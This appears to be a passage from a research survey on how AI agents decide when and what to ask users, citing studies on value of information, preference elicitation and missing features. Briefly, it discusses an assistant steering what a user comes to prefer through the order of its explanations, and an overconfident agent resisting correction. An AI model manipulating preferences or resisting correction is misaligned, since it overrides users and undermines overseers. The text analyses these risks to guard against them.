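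The penalty for each question in this test was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1, so REVOIR must have stopped after about two questions because it predicted almost no further improvement. Since the planner that knew the preferences still did better, a third or fourth well-chosen question might have helped. An agent that looks one question ahead can miss questions that are useful only together, as in Boutilier's ring of outcomes, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name this as a limitation.

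### Putting a price on each question

REVOIR's penalty for CondAmbigQA depends on the number of words in each message. In the tightest setting, there is no penalty for agent messages of up to 100 words or user messages of up to 50. Above these limits, the penalty rises steadily and reaches 1 at twice the limit. Ten short questions with short replies therefore incur no more penalty than one, although most people would find them more tiresome.

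*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the same penalty c to every question. The agent asks the question with the highest value of information if that value exceeds c. It calculates this value from the probabilities a language model outputs for each possible goal, before and after each imagined reply. Every question is multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so there are few replies to consider.

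The experiments tested the method in four settings. In a guessing game, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In a medical version, it had to identify one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients for a reward of 10. In the third setting, it saw a user's choices in five earlier rounds of flight bookings and had to predict which of three new flights she would prefer. In the last, it shopped online from instructions with details such as size or colour removed.

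The difference in rewards tests whether an agent responds to the stakes. Suppose a question would raise the chance of a correct guess from 80% to 84%. This increases the expected reward by 0.04 for an animal and 0.4 for a disease, so if asking subtracts 0.05 from the reward, the agent should ask only about the disease. An agent that always stops asking at 80% confidence would skip the question in both cases.

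Dong and colleagues compared the method with asking a fixed number of questions, with asking until the model was confident enough, and with not asking at all. They tuned the rivals separately for each cost. The value-of-information method matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions. These are its scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash when the animal and medical games were combined:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned rival |
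|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.00 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the best competing method was the one that asked no questions. The value-of-information agent could also have asked none, so its negative score suggests that it overestimated how much the replies would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where the stakes were highest.

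Dong and colleagues also supplied the possible questions and final actions in advance, so their results are evidence about how well an agent can choose among given questions, but not about how well it could write its own.

### Training a model to ask informative questions

REVOIR and the agent from Dong and colleagues both repeat their calculations in every conversation. A designer can instead train a model to ask good questions, which takes much less computation once people are using it. Two recent methods do this by rewarding information gain, and they differ in what the information is about.

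Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to assist a separate agent that handles customer requests with software tools. After each tool call, the small model either asks the customer a question or stays silent. If it asks, its reward is the change, after the customer's reply, in the average log probability per piece of text that it gives to a written description of the customer's true goal. For example, if the goal were a single word and the reply raised its probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward would be log 2, or about 0.69. The reward is negative if the reply lowers the average log probability, and zero if the model stays silent.

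They trained the model on retail tasks and tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. With one of those agents, the untrained model asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly reduced success, while the trained model asked 1.3 and increased success from 15.4% to 17.8%.

That agent succeeded in only 18% of tasks even when it received the full goal at the start, so asking questions could not have prevented most of its failures. In the airline tasks, it succeeded slightly more often with the trained model's questions (17.3%) than with the full goal (16%). Deng and colleagues suggest that the agent uses details better when it receives them gradually, but the difference is less than one task per run of 50.

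Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question for making the correct answer more likely, which is closer to the value of information. If two meanings lead to the same answer, finding out which one the user meant earns no reward. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" from a table that covers two years. An untrained model asks for more context, learns nothing and gives a wrong total. The trained model asks which period the user means and gives the right figure.

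Their method, CIGAsk, adds this reward to one for the accuracy of the final answer. A copy of the model that doesn't change during training measures how much each reply helps. When Li and colleagues let the model in training score its own questions instead, accuracy on a set of financial questions, measured from 0 to 1 by overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.795 to 0.607. Each result comes from a single training run.

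The information reward teaches a model what to ask but does little to teach it when. CIGAsk therefore adds 0.3 if the model asks about a request that the data label as ambiguous. It subtracts 0.3 if the model doesn't ask about an ambiguous request, or if it asks about a clear one. The table shows what each reward contributed on the financial questions:

| Rewards used, besides accuracy | Accuracy | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
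|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Information | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus and penalty | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The full method asked a question on 26% of clear requests. These unnecessary questions add up because only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test has the same proportion, then for every 100 requests the model would ask about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, so well over half of its questions would be unnecessary.

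The four methods therefore treat the user's effort quite differently:

| Method | A question counts as good if it | Price of the user's effort |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | improves the expected result | Long messages, or a fixed amount per question |
| Dong and colleagues | improves the expected result | A fixed amount per question |
| Deng and colleagues | makes the true goal more probable | None in the reward |
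| CIGAsk | makes the correct answer more probable | A penalty for asking about a clear request |

Deng and colleagues' model asks fewer questions after training because useless questions tend to lower its reward, but it still earns some reward for a question whose answer reveals only a trivial detail of the goal. They say a practical system would also need to check whether the benefit of asking justifies the burden. CIGAsk's penalty is the same for one unnecessary question as for three, and it can't reflect how busy a particular user is. With REVOIR or Dong and colleagues' method, a user could raise the penalty for asking questions during a meeting and lower it afterwards without retraining the model.

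### Intents that the agent did not guess

If the user's true intent is not among the agent's guesses, the agent can be confident and wrong. Suppose a user means a 1959 television broadcast of *Miracle on 34th Street*, and the agent lists only the 1947 film. Every reply it simulates comes from someone who means the 1947 film, so asking a question appears to have no value. An agent could reserve some probability for "something else", but without a description of that intent, it could not rate its answers against it.

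An open question can reveal an intent that is missing from REVOIR's list. If the agent asks which version the user means, she can name the broadcast, and REVOIR can add it to the list before its next decision. If the agent asks her to choose between the 1947 film and the remake, she can only say that she means neither. But REVOIR's simulated users all hold intents already on the list, so its estimate of a question's value leaves out the chance of learning a new one. It may therefore rate the two questions equally when the open one is better.

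Corrections offer some protection because a user can object to an answer even for a reason the agent didn't anticipate, but she has to notice the mistake. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read recorded conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. In six cases where the simulated user had rejected an answer, the readers found it satisfactory even though it conflicted with the meaning they had been told to adopt. A real user might have accepted the wrong actor's name.

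### Scores that are not probabilities

REVOIR's ratings can also leave it too uncertain. Suppose the user says plainly that she means the 1947 film, and the language model rates that interpretation 10 and each of the other four 2. Dividing by the total of 18 gives the right interpretation a probability of only 0.56, so the agent would expect a 44% chance of a correction. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues chose ratings because the probabilities a language model gives to a piece of text also depend on its length and on typing errors. But ratings have no fixed relation to how often an interpretation is right.

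The same language model guesses the intents, plays the user, writes the answers and rates them, so one mistaken fact can affect every step. If the model wrongly names the same actor as Santa in 1947 and 1994, it will merge the two interpretations, answer without asking and rate its wrong answer highly. REVOIR has no reference answer to check against while deciding. Its design allows different models for different steps, which might expose some of these errors, but the experiments used one model throughout to make the methods easier to compare.

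### Simulated users who answer too well

Language models played the users in all the performance tests of these four methods. In CondAmbigQA, the simulated user receives a written statement of the intended meaning and an unambiguous version of her question, and bases a one-sentence reply on them. In ADAPT, the simulated user has a full list of her preferences. If she is flexible about something, she is instructed to say so and to mention other options she would accept, so the assistant can learn more from one question than it asked for.

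Helpful simulated users can also spoil training. Deng and colleagues point out that if the user reveals her whole goal in reply to "Can you tell me more?", the model earns a high reward for a question that required no skill. They therefore trained with a stricter simulated user, who gives details only when a question is specific and relevant. Real customers are less predictable, since some volunteer everything at once and others ignore a precise question.

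Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with users who dismissed 20% of its questions with replies such as "I don't remember exactly." REVOIR did not account for such replies, but it still had the highest score with both Llama models when the first answer was final. In further tests with the smaller model, the researchers raised the share of dismissive replies to as much as 90%. The scores of REVOIR and its information-gain version held up, while those of ReAct fell.

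A dismissive reply neither informs nor misleads the agent. But if a hurried user says "the old one" when she means the 1973 version, the agent would shift its probabilities towards the 1947 film and might stop asking because it seemed to have enough information. None of these tests measured how often real people give such replies.

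## Questions that people can answer

A question that would settle a decision doesn't help if the person can't answer it. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that is learning how fast its passenger wants it to merge. Her ideal speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 30 mph. Asking whether she prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph would cut that range in half if she could answer correctly, but the two speeds feel the same to her. To avoid such questions, the agent needs a model that predicts how likely she is to give each answer.

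### Allowing for noisy answers

The usual model is Boltzmann noise, which has this formula:

P(she picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

With this model, the information gain from a question is the difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = the agent's uncertainty about her answer − the average uncertainty that would remain if it knew her preferences

Suppose that each mile per hour away from her ideal speed lowers the value of a merge by 1. The speeds 24.9 and 25.1 mph differ in value by at most 0.2, so she picks the better one at most 55% of the time. The agent's uncertainty about her answer is 1 bit. Given her ideal speed, it would still be about 0.993 bits, so her answer provides only about 0.007 bits of information about that speed. Asking whether she prefers 22 or 28 mph also divides the range at 25, but she would usually pick the better of these two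 speeds. Her answer would therefore provide about 0.76 bits, roughly a hundred times as much.

But the easier question relies more on the agent's assumptions. Suppose a passenger's ideal speed is 24.5 mph, and driving too slowly bothers her twice as much as driving too fast. She would choose 28 mph over 22, and the agent would wrongly conclude that her ideal is above 25.

An earlier method, volume removal, in effect looked for questions whose answers the robot could least predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that one of its best possible questions is asking a person to choose between two copies of the same behaviour, because she would pick each copy half the time. Under information gain, this is the worst possible question because her answer reveals nothing.

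The researchers compared the two methods with real people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and preferred the behaviour that the robot learned through information gain. Before the questions began, the researchers asked everyone to rank the features of the task, to encourage consistent answers. People who had not done this might have answered less reliably.

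It also helps to let people say that two options are about equal. In *DAPPER* (2025), participants judged which of two robot behaviours was closer to a given target. They called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, but when they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity. In *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a person instead sees two pairs of behaviours, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and states a preference only for that pair. Her choice of pair also gives the agent some evidence about how strong her preferences are.

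A question that is easy to answer can still be irrelevant to the agent's decision. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty, but they measure information about the reward, not the decision. An agent can instead use the same model of noisy answers to calculate the value of information, which accounts for both relevance and ease.

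### When a close call matters little

The questions that matter most to an agent's decision are often hard to answer, because once the agent has ruled out the clearly worse options, the remaining ones tend to be close in value. For example, the gambles in Chajewska and colleagues' medical study moved closer to each woman's point of indifference as the questions went on.

This matters less than it seems if the question offers the same options that the agent is choosing between. Suppose the agent does whatever the user says, and her mistakes follow the Boltzmann model. Her average loss is the difference in value multiplied by the chance that she picks the worse option:

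| Difference in value | Chance of picking the worse option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 |
| 1.3 | 21% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.01 |

The average loss never exceeds about 0.28, because she makes many mistakes only when each one costs her little.

The loss can be much larger if the agent applies a passenger's answer more widely than she expects. When she compares two speeds for one merge, she may be setting the speed for thousands of merges. The agent could instead ask about the combined effect, such as how many minutes a year she would give up for gentler merging, though she may find that harder to imagine.

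Options can also be hard to compare when they are far apart in value. Two insurance policies might differ by thousands of pounds, but the user would have to read both to find out which is better. A model in which people make mistakes only when options are close in value would wrongly predict that this choice is easy.

### The effort of judging a proposal

In Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, an assistant suggests changes to a piece of work, and the user accepts or rejects each one. Rewriting a whole program may improve it more than a small patch would, but the user can check the patch much more easily. Zhu and colleagues therefore include the effort of judging in their model:

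P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−κ[ΔV − ρg(d)])

ΔV is how much the change would improve the work in the user's eyes, and d is the size of the change. The function g(d) describes how the effort of checking grows with size, ρ is how strongly that effort puts her off, and κ is how decisively she responds. They illustrate the model with κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, g(d) = d² and an improvement equal to the size of the change, which gives these values:

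| Size of change | Improvement | Penalty for effort | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |

The last column is Fisher information, which measures how much the user's response can reveal about ρ. The response reveals little if the change is tiny, because almost anyone could check it, or huge, because almost everyone would reject it. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative size of change is one that the user will probably reject. An assistant that always makes the suggestion the user is most likely to accept may therefore never learn how large a change she is willing to check.

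When a user rejects a suggestion, she may dislike the change or may not want to spend time checking it. The assistant assigns a probability to each explanation. It also plans two suggestions ahead, taking into account what it would learn from her response to the first.

Zhu and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the user wanted to reach the end of one of four branching paths and the assistant could make five suggestions. When judging took a lot of effort, the user reached her goal in 51.5% of runs with the new method, compared with 21.5% for the best method that planned only one suggestion ahead. When judging took less effort, the new method did no better than simpler ones. In a separate test with two suggestions, it succeeded in 81.5% of runs, compared with 55.5% for a planner that also looked two steps ahead but ignored what it would learn from the first response.

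The simulated users followed the same formula that the assistant used to predict them. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the size of a change predicts how much effort a real person needs to judge it, and they acknowledge that the right measure probably depends on the task. A one-line code change that affects many other files may take longer to check than a long, self-contained one.

### Telling the person what to focus on

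People can attend to only a few things at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may carefully keep it away from a laptop but pay no attention to how close it comes to herself. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot ask about what such teaching left unclear.

The robot sorts features into three groups, using her demonstrations and a language model's judgement of what matters for the task. If the demonstrations were clear about a feature, the robot keeps what it learned. If they were unclear, it discards what they seemed to show and treats her preference as unknown. If a feature is probably irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple on the table, it assumes she hardly cares about it. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the unclear features, so the robot asks about those when it chooses questions by information gain. It also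 tells her which features it is unsure about and asks her to focus on them.

This explanation changes how the robot should interpret her answer. Suppose path A keeps the cup further from her than path B does, which adds 2 to the path's value for her, but closer to the laptop, which subtracts 3. If she considers both distances, path A is worse by 1, and she picks it 27% of the time. If she considers only the distance to herself, she picks it 88% of the time. A robot that wrongly assumed she was ignoring the laptop would take her choice of path B as a sign that she wants hot coffee closer to her. Merker and colleagues' model of the answerer therefore multiplies each feature's contribution by a number for how much attention she pays to it, which is zero for the features the robot asks her to ignore.

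In simulation, the new starting belief alone improved the reward by an average of 13.0% over standard active learning after five questions, and by 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in a kitchen scene where two features were unclear. The robot sometimes put a clear feature in the unclear group. This discarded useful information, and the robot did worse until it had asked enough questions to recover.

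In a study with 12 people, the new belief and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and using both helped more. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. But participants did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, nor did they significantly prefer having explanations. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features herself. The researchers told the robot which feature was unclear, so the study did not test what happens when the robot picks the wrong one.

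Answers about one feature alone don't show how to trade it off against the others. In the simulations with one unclear feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's focus as the robot becomes more certain, but have not yet tested this.

A robot's questions also give the person an impression of what it has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question may compare a low path that stacks the dishes correctly with a high path that doesn't, and the user may then think the robot is still unsure about stacking. If both paths stack the dishes correctly, the user can see that only the height is in doubt. Habibian and colleagues found that a robot that balanced gaining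 information with revealing what it had learned did show people what it knew, and learned as quickly as one that only sought information.

### Preferences that form during the conversation

Models of noisy answers usually assume that the person already has a preference but reports it imperfectly. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that people often form a preference only once they know enough about the subject. Someone buying her first hiking boots can say how much she wants to spend, but not how deep the grooves in the sole should be if she doesn't know that their depth affects where she can safely walk.

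Saracay and colleagues sort preferences by what a person needs to form them. A question is enough for some preferences, such as price. People may need to see examples for others, such as style, and may need an explanation for technical features. The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Everyone wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature, but people differed in which features they needed help with. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after reading an explanation.

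They then built a shopping test in which a simulated customer has a particular item in mind but is at first aware of only a few of her preferences. She becomes aware of more if the assistant asks, shows or explains the right things. The assistant has up to five turns before it recommends five items, and she picks one. With all her preferences stated at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had to draw them out through conversation, she ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time.

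None of the five language models tested explained technical features without being asked, and they often described their examples too briefly to teach the customer anything new. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

Drawing out more preferences did not always lead to better choices. On the clothing test, GPT-4.1-mini drew out 54% of the customer's preferences, and she got the right item 42% of the time. GPT-5.2 drew out only 46%, but she got the right item 56% of the time. GPT-5.2 also searched the catalogue much more thoroughly, which may explain part of the difference. An assistant that helps people form preferences still has to be selective. Explaining soles to a user will not help her choose if every boot in her size has the same kind of sole.

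The simulated customer has a fixed item in mind, so in this test her preferences are already settled and only hidden from her. The test cannot show whether a different explanation would have changed what she wanted. The study with real people doesn't show this either, because it recorded whether they stated a preference but not whether they would have stated the same one after seeing other examples.

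### How the wording affects the answer

Algorithms for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) have to assume what people are judging when they compare two pieces of behaviour. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people state their preferences so that the answers would fit that assumption better.

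Participants compared short routes in a delivery game. Each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and the destination earns 50. Suppose one route collects two coins in three moves but ends three steps further from the destination, while another gets three steps closer in three moves. The first route scores 2 points more at first but needs six more moves afterwards, so the second is 4 points better overall. If a user picks the first route for its immediate score, and the agent assumes she was judging the whole journey, it will infer that she values each coin at more than 3 points.

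Some participants saw either each route's score or how far the route fell short of the best possible play. They were not told to use these numbers, but their answers moved significantly towards whichever measure they saw. Training people to judge by one of the measures also worked, although training in the more demanding measure did not carry over significantly to a new game, perhaps because people were tired.

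Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted people's judgments slightly but significantly towards the immediate score. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to draw attention to the expected outcome instead made people judge significantly more by the quality of the decisions. Each group had only nine or ten people, so larger studies are needed to confirm these effects.

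The researchers had taught everyone how many points each thing was worth, so the experiments show that people can state different preferences without any change in what they value. They don't show whether the wording of a question can change what people value when they have no settled view.

### Helping people decide without steering them

There is a good case for helping people form preferences. If an assistant never mentions soles, the user may choose her boots by price and colour and learn only on a wet slope that soles matter. Saying nothing also influences her choice, because she then considers only the features she already knew about.

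But the assistant decides what to explain, so it can influence what she ends up wanting. Suppose there is a 70% chance that she will prefer light boots if it explains the benefits of low weight first, and a 40% chance if it explains the benefits of durability first. Otherwise she will prefer sturdy ones. The shop has excellent light boots, worth 10 to someone who wants light boots, and mediocre sturdy ones, worth 6 to someone who wants sturdy boots. Starting with weight gives an average value of 8.8, and starting with durability gives 7.6. An assistant that maximises her eventual satisfaction would therefore start with weight, which makes her more likely to want light boots even if everything it says is true.

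This process is riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because the choice of explanation affects which preferences the agent expects to learn. A basic assistance game avoids the problem only by treating those preferences as fixed, which is wrong if they form during the conversation. She may be happy with the light boots, and she may have had no earlier preference for the assistant to override. The worry is greater if the assistant earns more when she picks a particular boot, or if it learns to encourage the tastes that are easiest to satisfy.

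A designer could fix the content and order of the explanations in advance so that the assistant cannot choose them to suit itself, but someone would still have to decide on a fair default. The assistant could also ask the user about an important preference twice, in different words. If her answers conflict but lead to the same choice of boots, it can ignore the conflict. If they lead to different boots, it should tell her about the conflict and let her compare the two pairs.

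## When circumstances change or relevance is misjudged

Selective learning saves questions by skipping whatever the present decision does not need, so its main drawback appears when the decision changes. Suppose the travel assistant has learned only that avoiding the stop is worth less than £80 to its user, so the value could be £20 or £60. If the extra fare then falls to £40, the nonstop flight is equally likely to be £20 worse or £20 better for her, and the assistant has no reason to prefer either flight. If it had originally asked whether avoiding the stop was worth more than £40, either answer would have settled the new choice.

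Now suppose the assistant can ask only one question, and has to ask it before it knows the fares. The table shows the value of information for each question:

| Question | Extra fare is £80 | Extra fare is £40 | Both equally likely | £40 has a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is avoiding the stop worth more than £80? | £26.67 | £0 | £13.33 | £8.00 |
| Is it worth more than £40? | £20.00 | £6.67 | £13.33 | £10.67 |

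Asking about £80 is worth £6.67 more than asking about £40 if the extra fare is £80, and £6.67 less if it is £40. The assistant should therefore ask about £40 whenever that fare is the more likely of the two.

The same method works for any set of contingencies, provided the agent will know which one it faces by the time it chooses:

value of a question = Σ P(contingency) × value of the question in that contingency

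Preparing for more contingencies takes more questions, but the number depends on whether the contingencies involve the same preference. If 15 fares are possible, they divide the user's possible values into 16 ranges, and four yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. But if ten contingencies each depend on a separate yes-or-no preference, such as whether she minds a distant airport or a late arrival, the agent needs ten questions, and most of the answers will not matter for any one trip. If she can answer later, the agent does better by waiting. With the two fares equally likely, one question chosen after the agent sees the actual fare is worth £16.67 on average, compared with £13.33 for one chosen beforehand.

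### Learning for environments the agent has not seen

The food-gathering robot asked about the apple and the corn but not about the pear, which was out of reach. If someone removes a wall, the robot can reach the pear but has no information about how much its user likes pears. Lindner and colleagues designed the robot's method to find a good policy in a single environment. They suggest that future versions could look for a reward model that leads to good policies across a range of environments. The pear would be within reach in some of those, so the robot would have a reason to ask about it.

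It also helps if the robot keeps its whole belief over rewards, including how uncertain it is about the pear's value. Because that uncertainty is high, the robot can tell that it needs to ask. If a designer keeps only the average estimates, the guess about the pear looks as reliable as the estimate for the apple.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) starts from a similar failure. A user, Alice, adjusts the reward function of a flight-shopping assistant until it picks the flight she wants, a $7 nonstop. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she never sets a penalty for overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picks one during the adjustments. Given a new set of flights, the assistant buys an overnight flight that she would have paid to avoid.

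An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats Alice's reward function only as evidence that it produces good behaviour in the environment where she tested it. This correctly leaves her view of overnight flights uncertain, but it doesn't help the assistant choose. Active inverse reward design therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions. Both ignore stops, but one would lead to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but when she picks the second, the assistant learns that she dislikes flying overnight enough to pay more.

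This question has no value for the original booking, because the $7 flight is best whatever she thinks of overnight flights. Under this method, the assistant asks it because it seeks information about the whole reward function. This wastes questions when the agent faces only one decision, but here it prepares the assistant for flights it has not seen. The method doesn't predict which flights those will be, and an agent that predicted them well could learn less about her preferences and still be prepared.

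Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. A simulated user answered 20 questions about one environment, and the researchers then measured the agent's regret in 100 new environments. Asking the user to pick from small sets of randomly chosen reward functions led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Choosing the sets by information gain reduced regret substantially further, especially in the later questions, when little uncertainty remained.

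In another test, the simulated user cared about combinations of features, but one version of the agent assumed that each feature counted separately. It ended up with low uncertainty about her reward function but still had high regret in the new environments. Low uncertainty therefore does not show that the agent's model includes everything that matters. The method also cannot learn how much a feature matters if it never appears in the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues hope to reduce this problem by designing the training environments, though someone would have to know which features to include.

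### Three ways to misjudge relevance

The agent may account for a possibility but give it too little probability. Suppose the assistant gave a £40 fare difference only a 10% chance, so it asked about £80, and the difference turned out to be £40. Its choice is then £6.67 worse on average than if it had asked about £40. But the assistant still represents both the fare and the preference, so it can detect its uncertainty and ask again. This mistake does lasting harm mainly when the user can't reply in time or the agent can't undo its choice.

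The problem is more serious if the agent records a feature but wrongly treats it as irrelevant. Suppose the assistant records which flights are overnight but assumes that its user doesn't care. It uses the same assumption to calculate whether to ask about overnight flights. Under that assumption, no answer could change its choice, so it calculates that asking has no value and misses the chance to discover its mistake.

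More evidence may not help either. Hadfield-Menell analyses a robot that takes orders from a person and can do better than she would only if it sometimes departs from those orders. If the robot's model leaves out something she cares about, as the coffee robot's model left out the calorie budget, there will always be some probability that it acts suboptimally, however long it runs.

An agent can guard against this by occasionally checking the features it has dismissed. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a dismissed feature matters, in which case ignoring it would cost the user £3 on each of 200 trips. The expected loss is £6, so a question that takes £5 worth of the user's time is just worthwhile. Users are unlikely to answer a hundred such questions, but one open question, such as "Is there anything you would change about this booking?", covers all the dismissed features at once.

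Finally, the agent may have no way to represent the feature, such as whether a flight is overnight. It then can't assign a probability to a preference about that feature or write a question about it. It first needs some sign that its model is missing a feature.

### Noticing that something is missing

Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, built an agent that looks for signs that its model leaves out something relevant. In their example, a farming agent grows barley and believes that its reward depends only on the grain's yield and protein content. If two harvests have the same yield and protein but earn different rewards, this belief must be wrong. The agent then asks an expert what else affects its reward, rather than guessing. The expert might reply that bad publicity does, in which case the agent adds publicity to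 its model and observes it from then on.

Conflicting advice is another sign. If the expert recommends one action on one occasion and the opposite on another, and the agent sees no difference between the two, it asks what was different. The expert might answer that the temperature was high. The expert can also volunteer that using pesticide would have been better, which reveals an action the agent didn't know it could take.

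Innes and colleagues tested the agent on ten random decision problems with 21 yes-or-no variables each, or about two million possible combinations. It began with only two of the variables and learned from 3,000 trials and messages. Policy error is the average reward that the final policy loses compared with the best policy, and the rewards ran from 0 to 50. The table gives the results for the problems where the agent did best and worst:

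| Agent | Policy error, best case | Policy error, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores signs that its model is too small | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Asks what is missing | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Asks, and gets unrequested advice more readily | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| Knows all the variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Extra advice did not improve the final policy, because each message replaced a trial the agent could have learned from. An agent that knew all the variables did learn a better policy, but it often took three to eight times as long to run. A version that considered every possible link between variables, instead of keeping its model as simple as the evidence allowed, ran out of time or memory in at least 70% of simulations. Starting with a small model and enlarging it when necessary therefore saves time and memory.

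An agent can lack a concept without making worse decisions. In a test based on the barley example, the agent reached a nearly optimal policy. In one run, it never learned about weeds or insect infestation as separate concepts, but it still did well because it linked the number of insects directly to the size of the harvest.

Several assumptions make this problem easier than the one a household assistant faces. The agent observes its reward after every decision, and the reward is the same whenever the relevant variables are the same. The expert understands the whole problem and never gives false advice. Each decision takes a single step, although *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) extends this kind of dialogue with an expert to decisions that take several steps.

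A real user's reactions are noisier. If she praises one booking and complains about another that looks identical, the assistant may be missing a feature, or she may have been in a bad mood. An assistant that allows for mistakes can attribute any single conflict to one, so it should check whether the apparent mistakes form a pattern. If its model gives her a 5% chance of choosing the flight it ranks lower, one such choice is little evidence that the model is wrong. Three in a row, each time to avoid the same overnight flight, would have a probability of 1 in 8,000 under the model, so it is probably missing something.

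Even then, the agent learns about the missing feature only after something has gone wrong. That is acceptable if the result is an uncomfortable flight, but not if it is a broken heirloom. Locking unknown features doesn't help, because an agent can lock only the features it represents.

### What fills the gaps in a contract

People often delegate work without mentioning everything that matters. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with contracts, which also leave out many contingencies. Someone might agree to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 without saying what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. The parties may fail to think of a contingency, or decide that finding and describing contingencies would take too much effort. They may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, and plan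 to renegotiate or let a court decide.

An agent that asks only decision-relevant questions has similar reasons to leave gaps. But social norms and penalties outside a contract help fill its gaps, and a reward function usually lacks that support. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because she knows that breaking it would be wrong and that she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

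Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need to draw on norms from outside the reward function. They do not recommend programming a fixed list of norms, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, nobody may care whether the robot breaks the vase. But if the vase is sacred, even the patients may not want it broken.

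An assistive agent could handle preferences it hasn't learned in three ways, similar to how norms, courts and renegotiation fill gaps in a contract. A language model, trained on a great deal of text about what people usually expect, could supply defaults, so the agent would mainly need to ask how its user might differ from most people. Someone other than the user could also fill some gaps, as when an employer's travel policy rules out certain fares. And the agent can ask the user again when a new situation arises.

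Customary defaults suit typical users but may fail those with unusual needs. A worker who ignores a norm may suffer the consequences herself, but an agent that can describe a norm will not necessarily follow it, so its objective has to give the norm some weight. Renegotiation works only if the agent accepts the change. In business, one side may have to pay the other to agree to new terms. Similarly, an agent that is certain its reward function is correct could resist a correction, whereas an uncertain agent has a reason to accept it. This is another argument for keeping the whole belief.

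The comparison with contracts also shows a danger in learning one preference much better than the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an economic model by Holmstrom and Milgrom in which strong rewards for tasks that are easy to measure can reduce effort on tasks that are not. For example, teachers paid by test scores may neglect creative problem-solving. Similarly, a travel assistant that has learned exactly how much its user values money, but not how much she values comfort, might add two stops to her trip to save £1. The economic model suggests giving the well-measured goal less weight, so the assistant could ignore small savings until it has learned more about comfort.

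### Keeping old answers or asking again

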